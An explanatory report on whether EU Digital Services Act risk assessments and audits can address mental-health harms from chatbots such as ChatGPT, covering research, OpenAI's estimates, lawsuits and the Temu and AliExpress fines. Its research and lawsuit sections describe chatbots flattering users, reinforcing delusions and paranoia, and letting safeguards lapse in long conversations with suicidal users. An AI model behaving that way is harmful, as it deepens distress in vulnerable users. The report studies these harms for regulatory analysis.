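# Could the European Union's risk audits for large platforms cover mental health harms from chatbots?

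## The duties Europe places on very large online services

The *Digital Services Act* (DSA) is a European Union regulation of October 2022 on online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or help people find information supplied by others. Its heaviest rules apply only to the largest platforms and search engines. Each year their providers must study what harm their services may do to society, including to mental well-being. They must also take steps to reduce that harm, pay for an outside audit and publish the results. The drafters had social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six weeks after the regulation was signed.

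On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated the chatbot ChatGPT, a conversational AI product, as a very large online search engine. The extra duties apply from January 2027. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission's press release of that day, lists risks to users' "physical and mental well-being" among those that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce. Whether the duties can address the harm that chatbots may do to users' mental health depends on what the duties require and on how much of an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT counts as use of a search engine, which is still unsettled.

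### Which services the duties reach

The DSA covers companies anywhere in the world that offer intermediary services in the EU. These services include online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public, and online search engines. A platform or search engine enters the law's top tier when it has at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU and the Commission designates it. The DSA calls services in this tier very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). This report uses "very large service" for both.

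The figure of 45 million represents a tenth of the EU's population, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of reasons that open an EU law, and they guide how it is read but create no duties of their own. Under these recitals, a platform's users include anyone who sees or hears something on the service at least once in the period, even without an account or a click. A person who uses both the website and the app should, where possible, be counted once. Providers publish the number every six months. The Commission may rely on that number or on other information, so it can act even if a company withholds its count. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, and they end only if the service stays below the threshold for a full year.

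Whether these duties apply depends only on a service's size. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a service with so many users may have "a disproportionate impact in the Union" when something goes wrong. A small service is exempt from these particular duties even if it does its users great harm.

### The yearly cycle

Everything starts with a document that the company writes about itself. Under Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act*, the provider must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The first assessment is due on the day the duties begin, and another at least once a year after that. It must cover four families of risk:

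1. the spread of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or illegal hate speech;
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. negative effects on minors, on public health or through gender-based violence, as well as "serious negative consequences" for someone's physical and mental well-being.

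The last of these, Article 34(1)(d), is clumsily drafted. The word "serious" applies only to effects on well-being, while any "actual or foreseeable" negative effect on minors or public health counts. A chatbot's effect on a fourteen-year-old can therefore enter the assessment more easily than the same effect on an adult, whose distress must be serious before the provider has to address it under this heading. The DSA does not define "serious", but its recitals give a relevant example, interface design that may "stimulate behavioural addictions". For children, they add designs that exploit inexperience, intentionally or not.

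The provider must consider how severe and how probable each risk is. The recitals suggest asking how many people it could affect, whether the damage is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. Article 34 also requires the provider to examine its content moderation, its terms of service and their enforcement, its advertising, its data practices, and the design of its recommender systems (automated systems that select or rank what a user sees) "and any other relevant algorithmic system". That last phrase seems broad enough to cover a language model. The recitals also direct providers to look at information that is legal but contributes to a risk. This may be the most useful part of the text for chatbots, since a conversation that feeds someone's delusion or despair often breaks no law.

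Besides the yearly assessment, a provider must assess any feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks before launching it. A chatbot's memory, which carries information about a user from one conversation into later ones, could be such a feature. The DSA does not define "critical" either, and the provider is the first to judge whether an impact is critical.

Article 35 requires providers to mitigate the risks they find with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures tailored to those risks. It gives eleven examples, but providers choose which measures to use. Several of the examples would readily suit a chatbot: changing the design or features of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, strengthening internal testing, and adding age checks, parental controls or ways for minors to get support.

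Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, finds no sign that a provider must address every risk it has identified. On this reading, the company decides which risks to mitigate and how, under the Commission's supervision. That may go a little too far, because a provider that recorded a grave risk to its users and then did nothing would struggle to call its measures effective, and the recitals refer to mitigating "the systemic risks identified" without exceptions. Still, Article 35 does not require any particular safeguard. The provider must also consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, especially freedom of expression. A chatbot that shut down every conversation touching on suicide, for example, would reduce one risk but raise a question about its users' rights.

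Article 37 of the *Digital Services Act* requires the provider to undergo an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether it has met its duties under the Act. Because the provider pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, the Act includes rules to protect the auditor's independence. The auditor may not have sold the company other services on the same matters in the twelve months before the audit, and may not sell it any in the twelve months after. It may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets more detailed rules on procedure and method.

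The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Either of the last two comes with recommendations and a timetable. The company then has one month to respond with an implementation report. It may reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and sets out what it has done instead. If the auditor could not examine something or reach a view, the audit report must explain why.

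The auditor checks compliance with all of the DSA's due diligence obligations, including the duties to assess and reduce risks. Checking whether a company met those risk duties is different from measuring whether its users became more or less depressed. But Article 35 requires safeguards to be "effective", and it is hard to see how an auditor could call a safeguard effective without some evidence of what happened to the people it was meant to protect.

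To complete the cycle, Article 42 requires the provider to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with the results of its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and its response to the audit. The provider may remove passages that are confidential, would weaken security or could harm users, but it must give regulators the full version and its reasons for each removal. Because publication follows the audit, the public learns about risks long after the company records them. ChatGPT's first assessment, due by January 2027, may not be published until 2028.

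Article 38 also requires a very large service to offer, for each of its recommender systems, at least one version without profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Article 40 requires it to give data to vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them. The law professor Peers (2026) lists several more duties, including keeping a public repository of advertising data and having an independent compliance body.

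### Supervision and fines

National authorities enforce much of the DSA. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead. Only the Commission enforces the duties specific to very large services. It charges the companies an annual fee to cover the cost, up to 0.05% of a provider's worldwide net income, and can require them to hand over data and explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms.

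A case against a very large service usually begins with a request for information. If the answers leave the Commission suspecting a breach, it can open formal proceedings, which start an in-depth investigation but do not establish that the company broke the law. It may then send the company preliminary findings, its provisional view that the company is breaking the law. These findings are some evidence of how the Commission interprets the law, but they do not decide the case. The company can inspect the file and reply. It can also offer commitments, and if the Commission accepts them and makes them binding, the case may end there. Otherwise the Commission can adopt a decision of non-compliance, with or without a fine, which the company can challenge in the EU's courts. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case.

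The *Digital Services Act* lets national authorities and the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Supplying false or incomplete information can bring fines of up to 1%. To end a continuing breach, the authorities can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion and the maximum daily payment about €2.7 million.

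### A systemic risk and an individual injury

The whole cycle turns on the term "systemic risk", which the DSA never defines. Palumbo sets out two ways to understand it. A risk might be systemic because of where it comes from: the harm is of a familiar kind, to someone's privacy or health, and what is special is that a service of enormous reach produces it. Or a risk might be systemic because of what it damages, namely something that society as a whole relies on, such as public debate, in a way that no tally of individual cases would capture. Palumbo accepts both meanings and thinks the damage to social systems explains why legislators bothered with a new category at all. But no agreed theory yet explains how digital services cause such damage, and without one, companies and auditors lack a firm method. (The EU's AI Act uses the same term for risks from the most capable AI models, which may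 have few users.)

For mental health, the text suggests that systemic risk depends on how many individuals could be harmed. Article 34 refers to "the person's" well-being, in the singular, and one consideration in the recitals is whether a risk could affect "a large number of persons". If a chatbot feature seriously harmed one user in 10,000, few doctors would ever see a case, and a court would treat each one on its own facts. Yet among 45 million users, the smallest number that brings a service under these duties, 4,500 people would be harmed, and a single company could quickly change the feature for all of them. The systemic risk is the feature's tendency to cause such injuries across all its users, rather than any one person's injury.

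Lawsuits and risk assessments therefore need different evidence. A court must decide whether the chatbot harmed a particular person, who may already have been ill or had other troubles. A risk assessor needs to know whether the design makes harm more likely across many users, and how bad the harm is. One death can alert the assessor to a danger but cannot show how common it is. Good statistics can show that a feature makes harm more common, even if it remains quite uncertain which users would have been harmed anyway.

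The DSA works through process and design partly because much of the material that contributes to a systemic risk is lawful, so an order to delete it would make little sense. The company also knows far more than any regulator about how its service works, and the recitals treat research by outsiders as a way to narrow that gap. Legislators therefore required companies to look for risks, act on them and show what they did. Palumbo places this in a longer trend of handing regulatory work to the managers of private firms, and warns that companies end up deciding, at least at first, what contested public values require of them. Mental well-being is less contested than civic discourse, but how much distress is tolerable in a popular product is still a political question, and the company that sells the product answers it first.

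Fines under the DSA go to public budgets and don't compensate users who have been harmed. A user can complain to the national coordinator under Article 53, and Article 54 preserves the right to seek compensation, under EU and national law, for loss that a company caused by breaching its DSA duties. The claimant has to prove the breach, the loss and the link between them. If a provider assessed a risk properly and took reasonable and effective measures, but a user still came to harm, the provider has broken no duty under the DSA and owes that user nothing under Article 54. Any claim the user has would fall under ordinary liability law.

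## What is known about chatbots and mental health

To assess a risk under Article 34, OpenAI first has to identify what could go wrong. Researchers, clinicians and plaintiffs describe four main kinds of harm. A chatbot may respond badly to someone who is thinking about suicide. It may reinforce a delusion. Users may become emotionally dependent on it and find it hard to stop using it. Time spent with it may also replace time with other people or professional care. One person can suffer all four, but not all of them can be found in the transcript, which would include a bad reply to a suicidal message but not the loss of a friendship.

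### How a chatbot could do harm

Most explanations begin with training. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the model can learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "proxy failure". The developer wants answers that serve people in the long run, but trains the model on whether raters liked the answers, which is easier to collect.

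Their paper takes its title from a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him and tells a chatbot so. The chatbot treats the suspicion as reasonable. He takes its fluent, confident reply as independent confirmation and states the suspicion more strongly in his next message. Because the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, the stronger message draws a stronger reply. This loop repeats more times in a long conversation. A chatbot with memory can carry it into the next conversation, when a fresh start might have broken it.

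Dohnány and colleagues tested part of this account in a simulation with no human subjects. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a worker with varying degrees of paranoia whose team had not invited them to lunch. Another copy played a chatbot with one of six characters, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, a separate copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Paranoia on either side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, with regression coefficients of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. The user-to-chatbot result is more useful because it suggests that this model adapts to a paranoid user in an unhelpful way. The chatbot-to-user result is weak evidence about people, since the "user" was also a language model. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce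 paranoia.

Two of the authors report similar dynamics among patients in British clinics with emerging psychosis or mania. They expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk because such people often form confident beliefs on little evidence. But they call much of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the loop is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is also cautious. It describes "emerging research" in which chatbots encouraged delusional thinking in people who were already vulnerable.

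For suicidal users, the main concern is that safeguards may fail in long conversations. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations and researching how to make them work across multiple conversations. It added that its filters had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. Sycophancy could increase the risk, since a model that tends to agree with its user may agree that life is hopeless.

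Emotional reliance has more to do with how a chatbot behaves. It answers at any hour, remembers what its user told it, and can sound as if it cares. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with companion chatbots, describes users who disclosed a problem, received support and then returned for more. One participant was sad to have no one but an AI to vent to. Another had a romantic relationship with a chatbot, which said how much it hurt to see them "remain stuck". Emotional dependence coincided with harm to relationships 25 times in the study's data, the third-highest count of any category, but the data don't show which came first.

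*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a review of the research, describes users of the companion app Replika who felt intense loss when the company altered the chatbot or ended the relationship. If a company suddenly made an affectionate chatbot more distant as a safeguard against dependence, it could hurt the people who already depended on it.

On displacement, Dohnány and colleagues point out that a chatbot carries no risk of rejection and makes no demands. A socially anxious person may therefore prefer it to company, and lose both the practice that would help them recover and the friends who might question a false belief. Displacement of professional care is harder to judge. Many people turn to chatbots because they face a long wait for therapy, and their realistic alternative may be no help at all. The effect is quite different when a chatbot keeps someone away from an available psychiatrist,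 even if the conversations look the same.

### How many users show signs of distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI on 27 October 2025, estimates how often these problems appear in ChatGPT. The company also claimed that an update to its GPT-5 model had sharply reduced undesired responses.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses in actual use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
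|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%* | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

*This figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week in 2025, so 0.15% is about a million people and 0.07% is almost half a million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

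To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad responses, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for matching conversations. The estimates count signs in text, and nobody diagnosed the users. OpenAI warns that the figures could change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in method matter a great deal when counting something rare. For example, if 7 users in 10,000 really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, it will flag about 17 people in 10,000, about 10 of them wrongly. A detector that flags fewer healthy people will usually miss more ill ones. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off, but its announcement gives no figure for either kind of error.

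More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones, and any two of them agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair". If both verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 50%, so the experts did clearly better than chance but still disagreed about roughly one response in four. An auditor who relied on a single clinician could therefore reach a different result by choosing a different one. The agreement figures cover only ChatGPT's responses, so they are not evidence for the estimates of how many users are in distress.

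OpenAI's claimed improvements also need careful reading. OpenAI counts a response as "undesired" if it goes against the company's own guides. It measured the fall in undesired responses in actual use against the August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The announcement gives the size of each fall but not the starting rate, so a 65% fall could have left one undesired response in 30 or one in 3,000.

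On OpenAI's automated tests, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and related problems, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. In an addendum to the model's technical documentation, OpenAI says it built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled poorly. Choosing cases this way helps find faults, but it also tends to make a new model look better by comparison.

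### Trials and cohort studies

The best-known early research came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025. According to Dohnány and colleagues, two studies found that heavy chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, and that the most isolated participants accounted for much of this. One was a randomised trial, but it was not designed to show whether chatbots make people lonely. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that the trial compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, and had no group that went without one. The researchers could therefore compare voice with text fairly, but the link with heavy use is a correlation, which could arise because lonely people talked to the chatbot more.

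*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports another trial, which did include people who used no companion chatbot. Researchers randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

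This is some evidence that a few weeks with a companion chatbot doesn't make the average person lonelier, but it provides almost no information about rare injuries. If the researchers split the participants evenly, each group had about 90 people, and a harm that affects one user in 1,000 would most likely affect nobody in a group that size. Three weeks may also be too short to detect a dependence that takes months to form.

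*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a cohort study of longer use, meaning it followed people without controlling how they used chatbots. It surveyed 1,182 adult American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep using them, to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more. Continued use was associated with lower well-being, mostly explained by less time with other people in person. The pattern also appeared among users who had not come for companionship, which makes it relevant to a general-purpose product like ChatGPT.

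However, the associations were tiny. People whose initial use was one standard deviation above average (more intensive than about five in six users) had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later through continued use. A difference that small would not be noticeable in one person, although a small average can hide serious harm to a few people.

A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot show that anyone's social life shrank. They also measured it at the same time as the latest chatbot use and well-being. A person who became depressed for some other reason might see fewer friends and talk to Character.AI more, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, which helps but cannot account for what happened during the year. Nearly 63% of participants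 did not take the second survey, and heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for the differences they could observe. The study also had no comparison group of non-users.

The evidence of benefit is mixed and often no stronger than the evidence of harm. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness and help people feel heard. Dohnány and colleagues mention users who reported feeling happier and even having fewer suicidal thoughts. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a group that one team of researchers called "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but also scored higher on problematic use. A risk assessment that measured only loneliness or only dependence would miss part of the effect on these people. Good results from a chatbot built to deliver therapy would also be weak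 evidence about ChatGPT, which has a different purpose. Dohnány and colleagues note that the rules for medical software don't cover ChatGPT because its maker does not market it as a medical product.

Researchers have no settled measure of dependence on chatbots. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questionnaires with young adults' own accounts of whether they depended on AI, and found that some questionnaires did not match those accounts, particularly where they relied on time spent. An enthusiastic user could also say yes to one item, on whether they would like to use chatbots in their own job, without having any psychological trouble.

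### The lawsuits

Much of the public concern comes from American lawsuits. The first prominent one was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Setzer had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*, and Garcia alleged that the product was to blame for his death. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in principle to settle her case and those of other families. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court never decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. It dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

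In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into despair when a trusted person might have urged him to get help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They are suing for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless.

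A California court has since grouped *Raine* with similar cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one judge can manage them all. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases as of February 2026, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 as of 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law.

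Several cases concern delusions. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's paranoia and directed it at her before he killed her and himself (Fortune, 2025). Kate Fox blames GPT-4o's flattery and human-like manner for the delusions of her husband, Joe Ceccanti, who later died. Her lawyers say he had used ChatGPT without trouble before that model was released (Tech Justice Law, *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*). If so, the timing suggests that the model may have contributed to his illness, though it could also be a coincidence.

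In one of the newest cases, Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations about Stoic philosophy with his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died in April 2026. He says that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The conversations took place about five months after OpenAI announced the model it described as safer. If the allegation is true, the problem persisted after that announcement, although a single failure is compatible with a large fall in the failure rate.

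State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight others on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), those eight mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and they also present sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to increase use and build dependency. The states' suits are closer to a regulator's concerns than the families' suits because they focus on how OpenAI designed and promoted ChatGPT for everyone.

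These are all allegations. Transcripts and internal documents may show exactly how a safeguard failed, which no survey can do, but they don't show how often it fails.

### The missing comparison group

OpenAI's estimates cannot show whether ChatGPT makes distress more or less common. People may turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis, so the share of distressed users could be high even if ChatGPT helped all of them. A fall in that share could mean that users felt better or that the most troubled had stopped confiding in it. To determine ChatGPT's effect, a regulator would need to know what happened to similar people who did not use it, or who used a different version.

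*Optimising for Flourishing* finds relatively little research that estimates the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one. Researchers would have to use interviews, questionnaires or health records for such a study, because people without a chatbot produce no conversations to scan for the signs that OpenAI counts. They might also need to follow people for years, since someone whose social skills were slowly eroding might not feel lonely at first.

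Comparing two versions of ChatGPT would be more practical and closer to what Article 35 requires, because a provider has to show that its safeguards are effective, not that its whole product is good for people. OpenAI could randomly choose which users receive a new safeguard first, or who starts with memory switched off, and compare how the groups fare. Rare harms would require very large groups. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, detecting a feature that doubled the rate would take about 34,000 people in each group, by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a safeguard that cut the rate by a tenth would take about two million in each. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run studies of this size, which few university researchers could do.

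Any such trial would also have to measure how users are doing, as well as what ChatGPT writes to them. Burns (2025), in *Europe's Regulatory Failure on Generative AI and Mental Health*, objects that the DSA leaves this work to technology companies staffed by engineers, in a field where even specialists lack consistently reliable measures. This is a reasonable objection, but it is a better argument for putting clinicians in charge of the measurements than for not measuring. Europe also lacks more basic data. OpenAI's announcement does not break its estimates down by country or age, so the Commission cannot use it to work out how many of the users in distress live in the EU or how many are children.

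## Temu and AliExpress: when a risk assessment falls short

OpenAI's missing data could become a legal problem. In 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress, partly because they had based their risk assessments on poor evidence. Both cases concern illegal goods, not mental health, but Article 34 requires the same diligence for every risk it lists.

### What companies have published so far

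The widest survey of these assessments is the second yearly report of the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a body where the national Digital Services Coordinators work with the Commission. The report, dated 1 July 2026, draws on the published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, as well as audit reports and submissions from researchers and campaign groups.

Some of the companies were quite candid about mental well-being. The fashion retailer Zalando described a feedback loop in which the more people use its shop, the better its algorithms match what they see to their tastes. It said that repeatedly seeing the same beauty standards may harm them over time. Shein, another clothes seller, named unlimited scrolling and compulsive spending. Both passages explain how harm could happen, but none of the company passages on well-being that the Board quotes includes an estimate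 of how many customers are harmed, or any other number.

The Board says risks to well-being are prominent, to varying degrees, on all the services. It adds that recommender systems built to hold people's attention may lead to addiction-like behaviour even when nothing they show is harmful. This is the issue in the Commission's cases against TikTok and Instagram. A chatbot could also lead to such behaviour even if each of its messages, read alone, looks kind and sensible.

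The report covers chatbots only briefly, partly because none of the 25 services was a stand-alone chatbot. One sentence notes concerns about their effect on minors' mental well-being. Campaign groups also warned that chatbots inside large platforms may contribute to misinformation, grooming and the spread of child sexual abuse material. The pages on well-being mention generative AI only as something that may worsen unrealistic beauty standards and don't discuss delusions or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

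The safeguards that companies reported are only partly useful as an example for OpenAI. Some search engines respond to queries about suicide by directing people to family, friends and mental health professionals. That suits a service people use for a few seconds, but ChatGPT may continue a conversation with the same person for hours after showing a helpline number.

Above all, the assessments lack evidence that safeguards work. The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services to report best practices, yet for the second year running the Board declined to call any practice "best" or even "good". It warns that a measure may be common because it is cheap, and gives the example of screen-time tools, which companies list without showing that they help. Some campaign groups asked companies to publish metrics, including the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature on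 different groups of users. A baseline would also help. If a company reports that 2% of its teenage users are still scrolling after midnight, nobody can tell whether its bedtime reminders work without knowing the figure from before it introduced them.

A German federation of women's counselling centres told the Board that assessments often examine abuse only on the platform, while its centres see the same abuse continue in victims' lives offline. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by studying only its transcripts.

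### Temu's assessment and the test purchases

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese marketplace, €200 million. It was the first decision under the DSA's risk assessment rules and the largest DSA fine up to then, exceeding X's €120 million fine for transparency failures, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service. It seriously underestimated how often customers were likely to come across illegal items. It also did not properly examine how its design, including its recommender systems and influencer promotions, could spread those items.

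To show that Temu had underestimated the problem, the Commission needed its own evidence, so it had an independent testing organisation buy goods from Temu as a mystery shopper. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child.

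The press release gives no exact percentages and refers to "selected" chargers. If the testers picked items that looked suspicious, the failure rate would be higher than for all chargers on Temu. Customs and market surveillance authorities also found high rates of non-compliance in the categories they tested, so a chance result is unlikely. However, officials looking for dangerous goods may also pick the worst products. Outsiders could run such tests too. *Temu sanctioned for not checking risks posed to European consumers* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, cites BEUC's May 2024 complaint and product tests that consumer groups published in February 2025.

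Temu called the fine disproportionate. Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports that the company said the decision concerned its first DSA assessment and did not reflect its current systems. The Commission took 19 months from opening its case to imposing the fine. This delay is a weakness of the procedure, especially for chatbots, which change faster than shops. If the Commission took as long over ChatGPT's first assessment, OpenAI might have retired the models described in that assessment by the time of any fine.

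Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit an action plan, and on 26 October the Commission announced that it had accepted one. Under the plan, Temu will analyse the risks of its own platform, the limits of its content moderation and the role of its recommender systems. It will also examine how sellers use its features to promote illegal goods, and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months, until around the end of February 2027, to produce an interim assessment covering the half-year to 30 November. That assessment should first indicate what the Commission accepts as a reliable metric, but it will come too late for OpenAI to use in its own first assessment.

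The case has since shifted from Temu's analysis to its safeguards. *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published by the European Commission on 17 November 2026, describes ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. Temu can still contest these findings.

Consumer law produced a quicker change to Temu's design. The DSA investigation that began in October 2024 also covers addictive design, as the European Outdoor Group, a trade body, noted. But Temu agreed under consumer protection rules, on 26 November 2026, to stop making people play games such as "spin the wheel" before they could enter the shop. It also agreed to drop messages like "almost sold out" that press people to buy, according to the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). The authorities could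 object to these practices without first showing that Temu had assessed them badly. A risk assessment is more useful for harms not yet named in any rule, which include many of the possible harms from chatbots.

### AliExpress and the difference between assessing and mitigating

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another Chinese marketplace, €550 million, the largest DSA fine so far. AliExpress had 193 million European users in 2025 (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). Unlike the Temu fine, the AliExpress fine covered both a poor risk assessment and poor safeguards.

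CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, a European documentation centre's account of the decision, separates the two kinds of failure. In its assessments, AliExpress overestimated how well it detected illegal products and did not realistically account for its human moderators' workload. It did not adequately examine its recommender and advertising systems, although the Commission's tests found that they promoted many illegal products before AliExpress removed them. It measured its moderation with a single figure, which did not properly show whether the system stopped illegal products from appearing or reappearing in similar form.

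AliExpress's safeguards also failed in practice. Illegal products stayed on the site for several weeks after AliExpress had detected them, and shops kept trading despite sanctions. Some sellers deliberately put goods in the wrong category to avoid stricter checks, and AliExpress had too few staff to catch them. Sellers also evaded a system that required permission to sell branded goods.

A company fails to assess a risk when it does not properly find out how its service may cause harm. It fails to mitigate the risk when it does not take reasonable and effective steps against that harm. One failure often leads to the other. In its preliminary findings of July 2025, the Commission thought that Temu's weak assessment might have led to inadequate safeguards. But a company can also describe a danger well and do little about it, or have decent safeguards by luck without ever having studied the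 danger.

The distinction matters for mental health because the two failures require different proof. To establish that a chatbot company had assessed its risks badly, the Commission could show that the company left out relevant evidence that it had or could easily have gathered. The Commission would not have to prove that the chatbot made anyone ill. To establish that the safeguards were ineffective, it would need evidence of how they performed.

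AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*), so the EU's courts may disagree with the Commission about how much evidence a company must provide. The Commission counted the newness of the DSA in AliExpress's favour when it set the fine. OpenAI may find that argument harder to make in 2027, more than four years after the law's adoption, though it could argue that nobody has yet applied these duties to a chatbot.

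### A chatbot assessment under the same standard

Together, the decisions require a company to use specific evidence about its own service, measure whether its safeguards reduce the risk, and examine how its design could increase it.

Suppose a chatbot company submits a risk assessment listing its safety policies. The chatbot refuses to give self-harm instructions, shows a helpline number when someone mentions suicide, and suggests a break after a long session. Psychiatrists advised on all of these policies. The company concludes that the remaining risk is low but includes no data on how its users fared.

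This assessment would probably fail. It describes what the company intends the chatbot to do, and competitors could list much the same intentions. The company has conversation logs, complaints and perhaps lawsuits that could show what the chatbot does in practice. The assessment also omits the design features most likely to matter, such as memory, sycophancy and safeguards that weaken in long conversations. If the company relies on staff to review dangerous conversations, it should compare the number of reviewers with the number of conversations, as AliExpress should have done with its moderators.

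Any numbers the company added would need to measure the right thing. If it reported showing the helpline ten million times, the Commission would know how often the safeguard operated, but not whether anyone called or was safer afterwards. OpenAI's own estimates of how many users show signs of distress would be a much better start, but a small percentage would not settle the matter. When the Commission fined AliExpress, Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said that "Scale is not an excuse" (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

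The Commission could find most of these faults by comparing the assessment with the product and the company's records. It would be much harder to show, as the Commission did with Temu, that the company had underestimated the harm.

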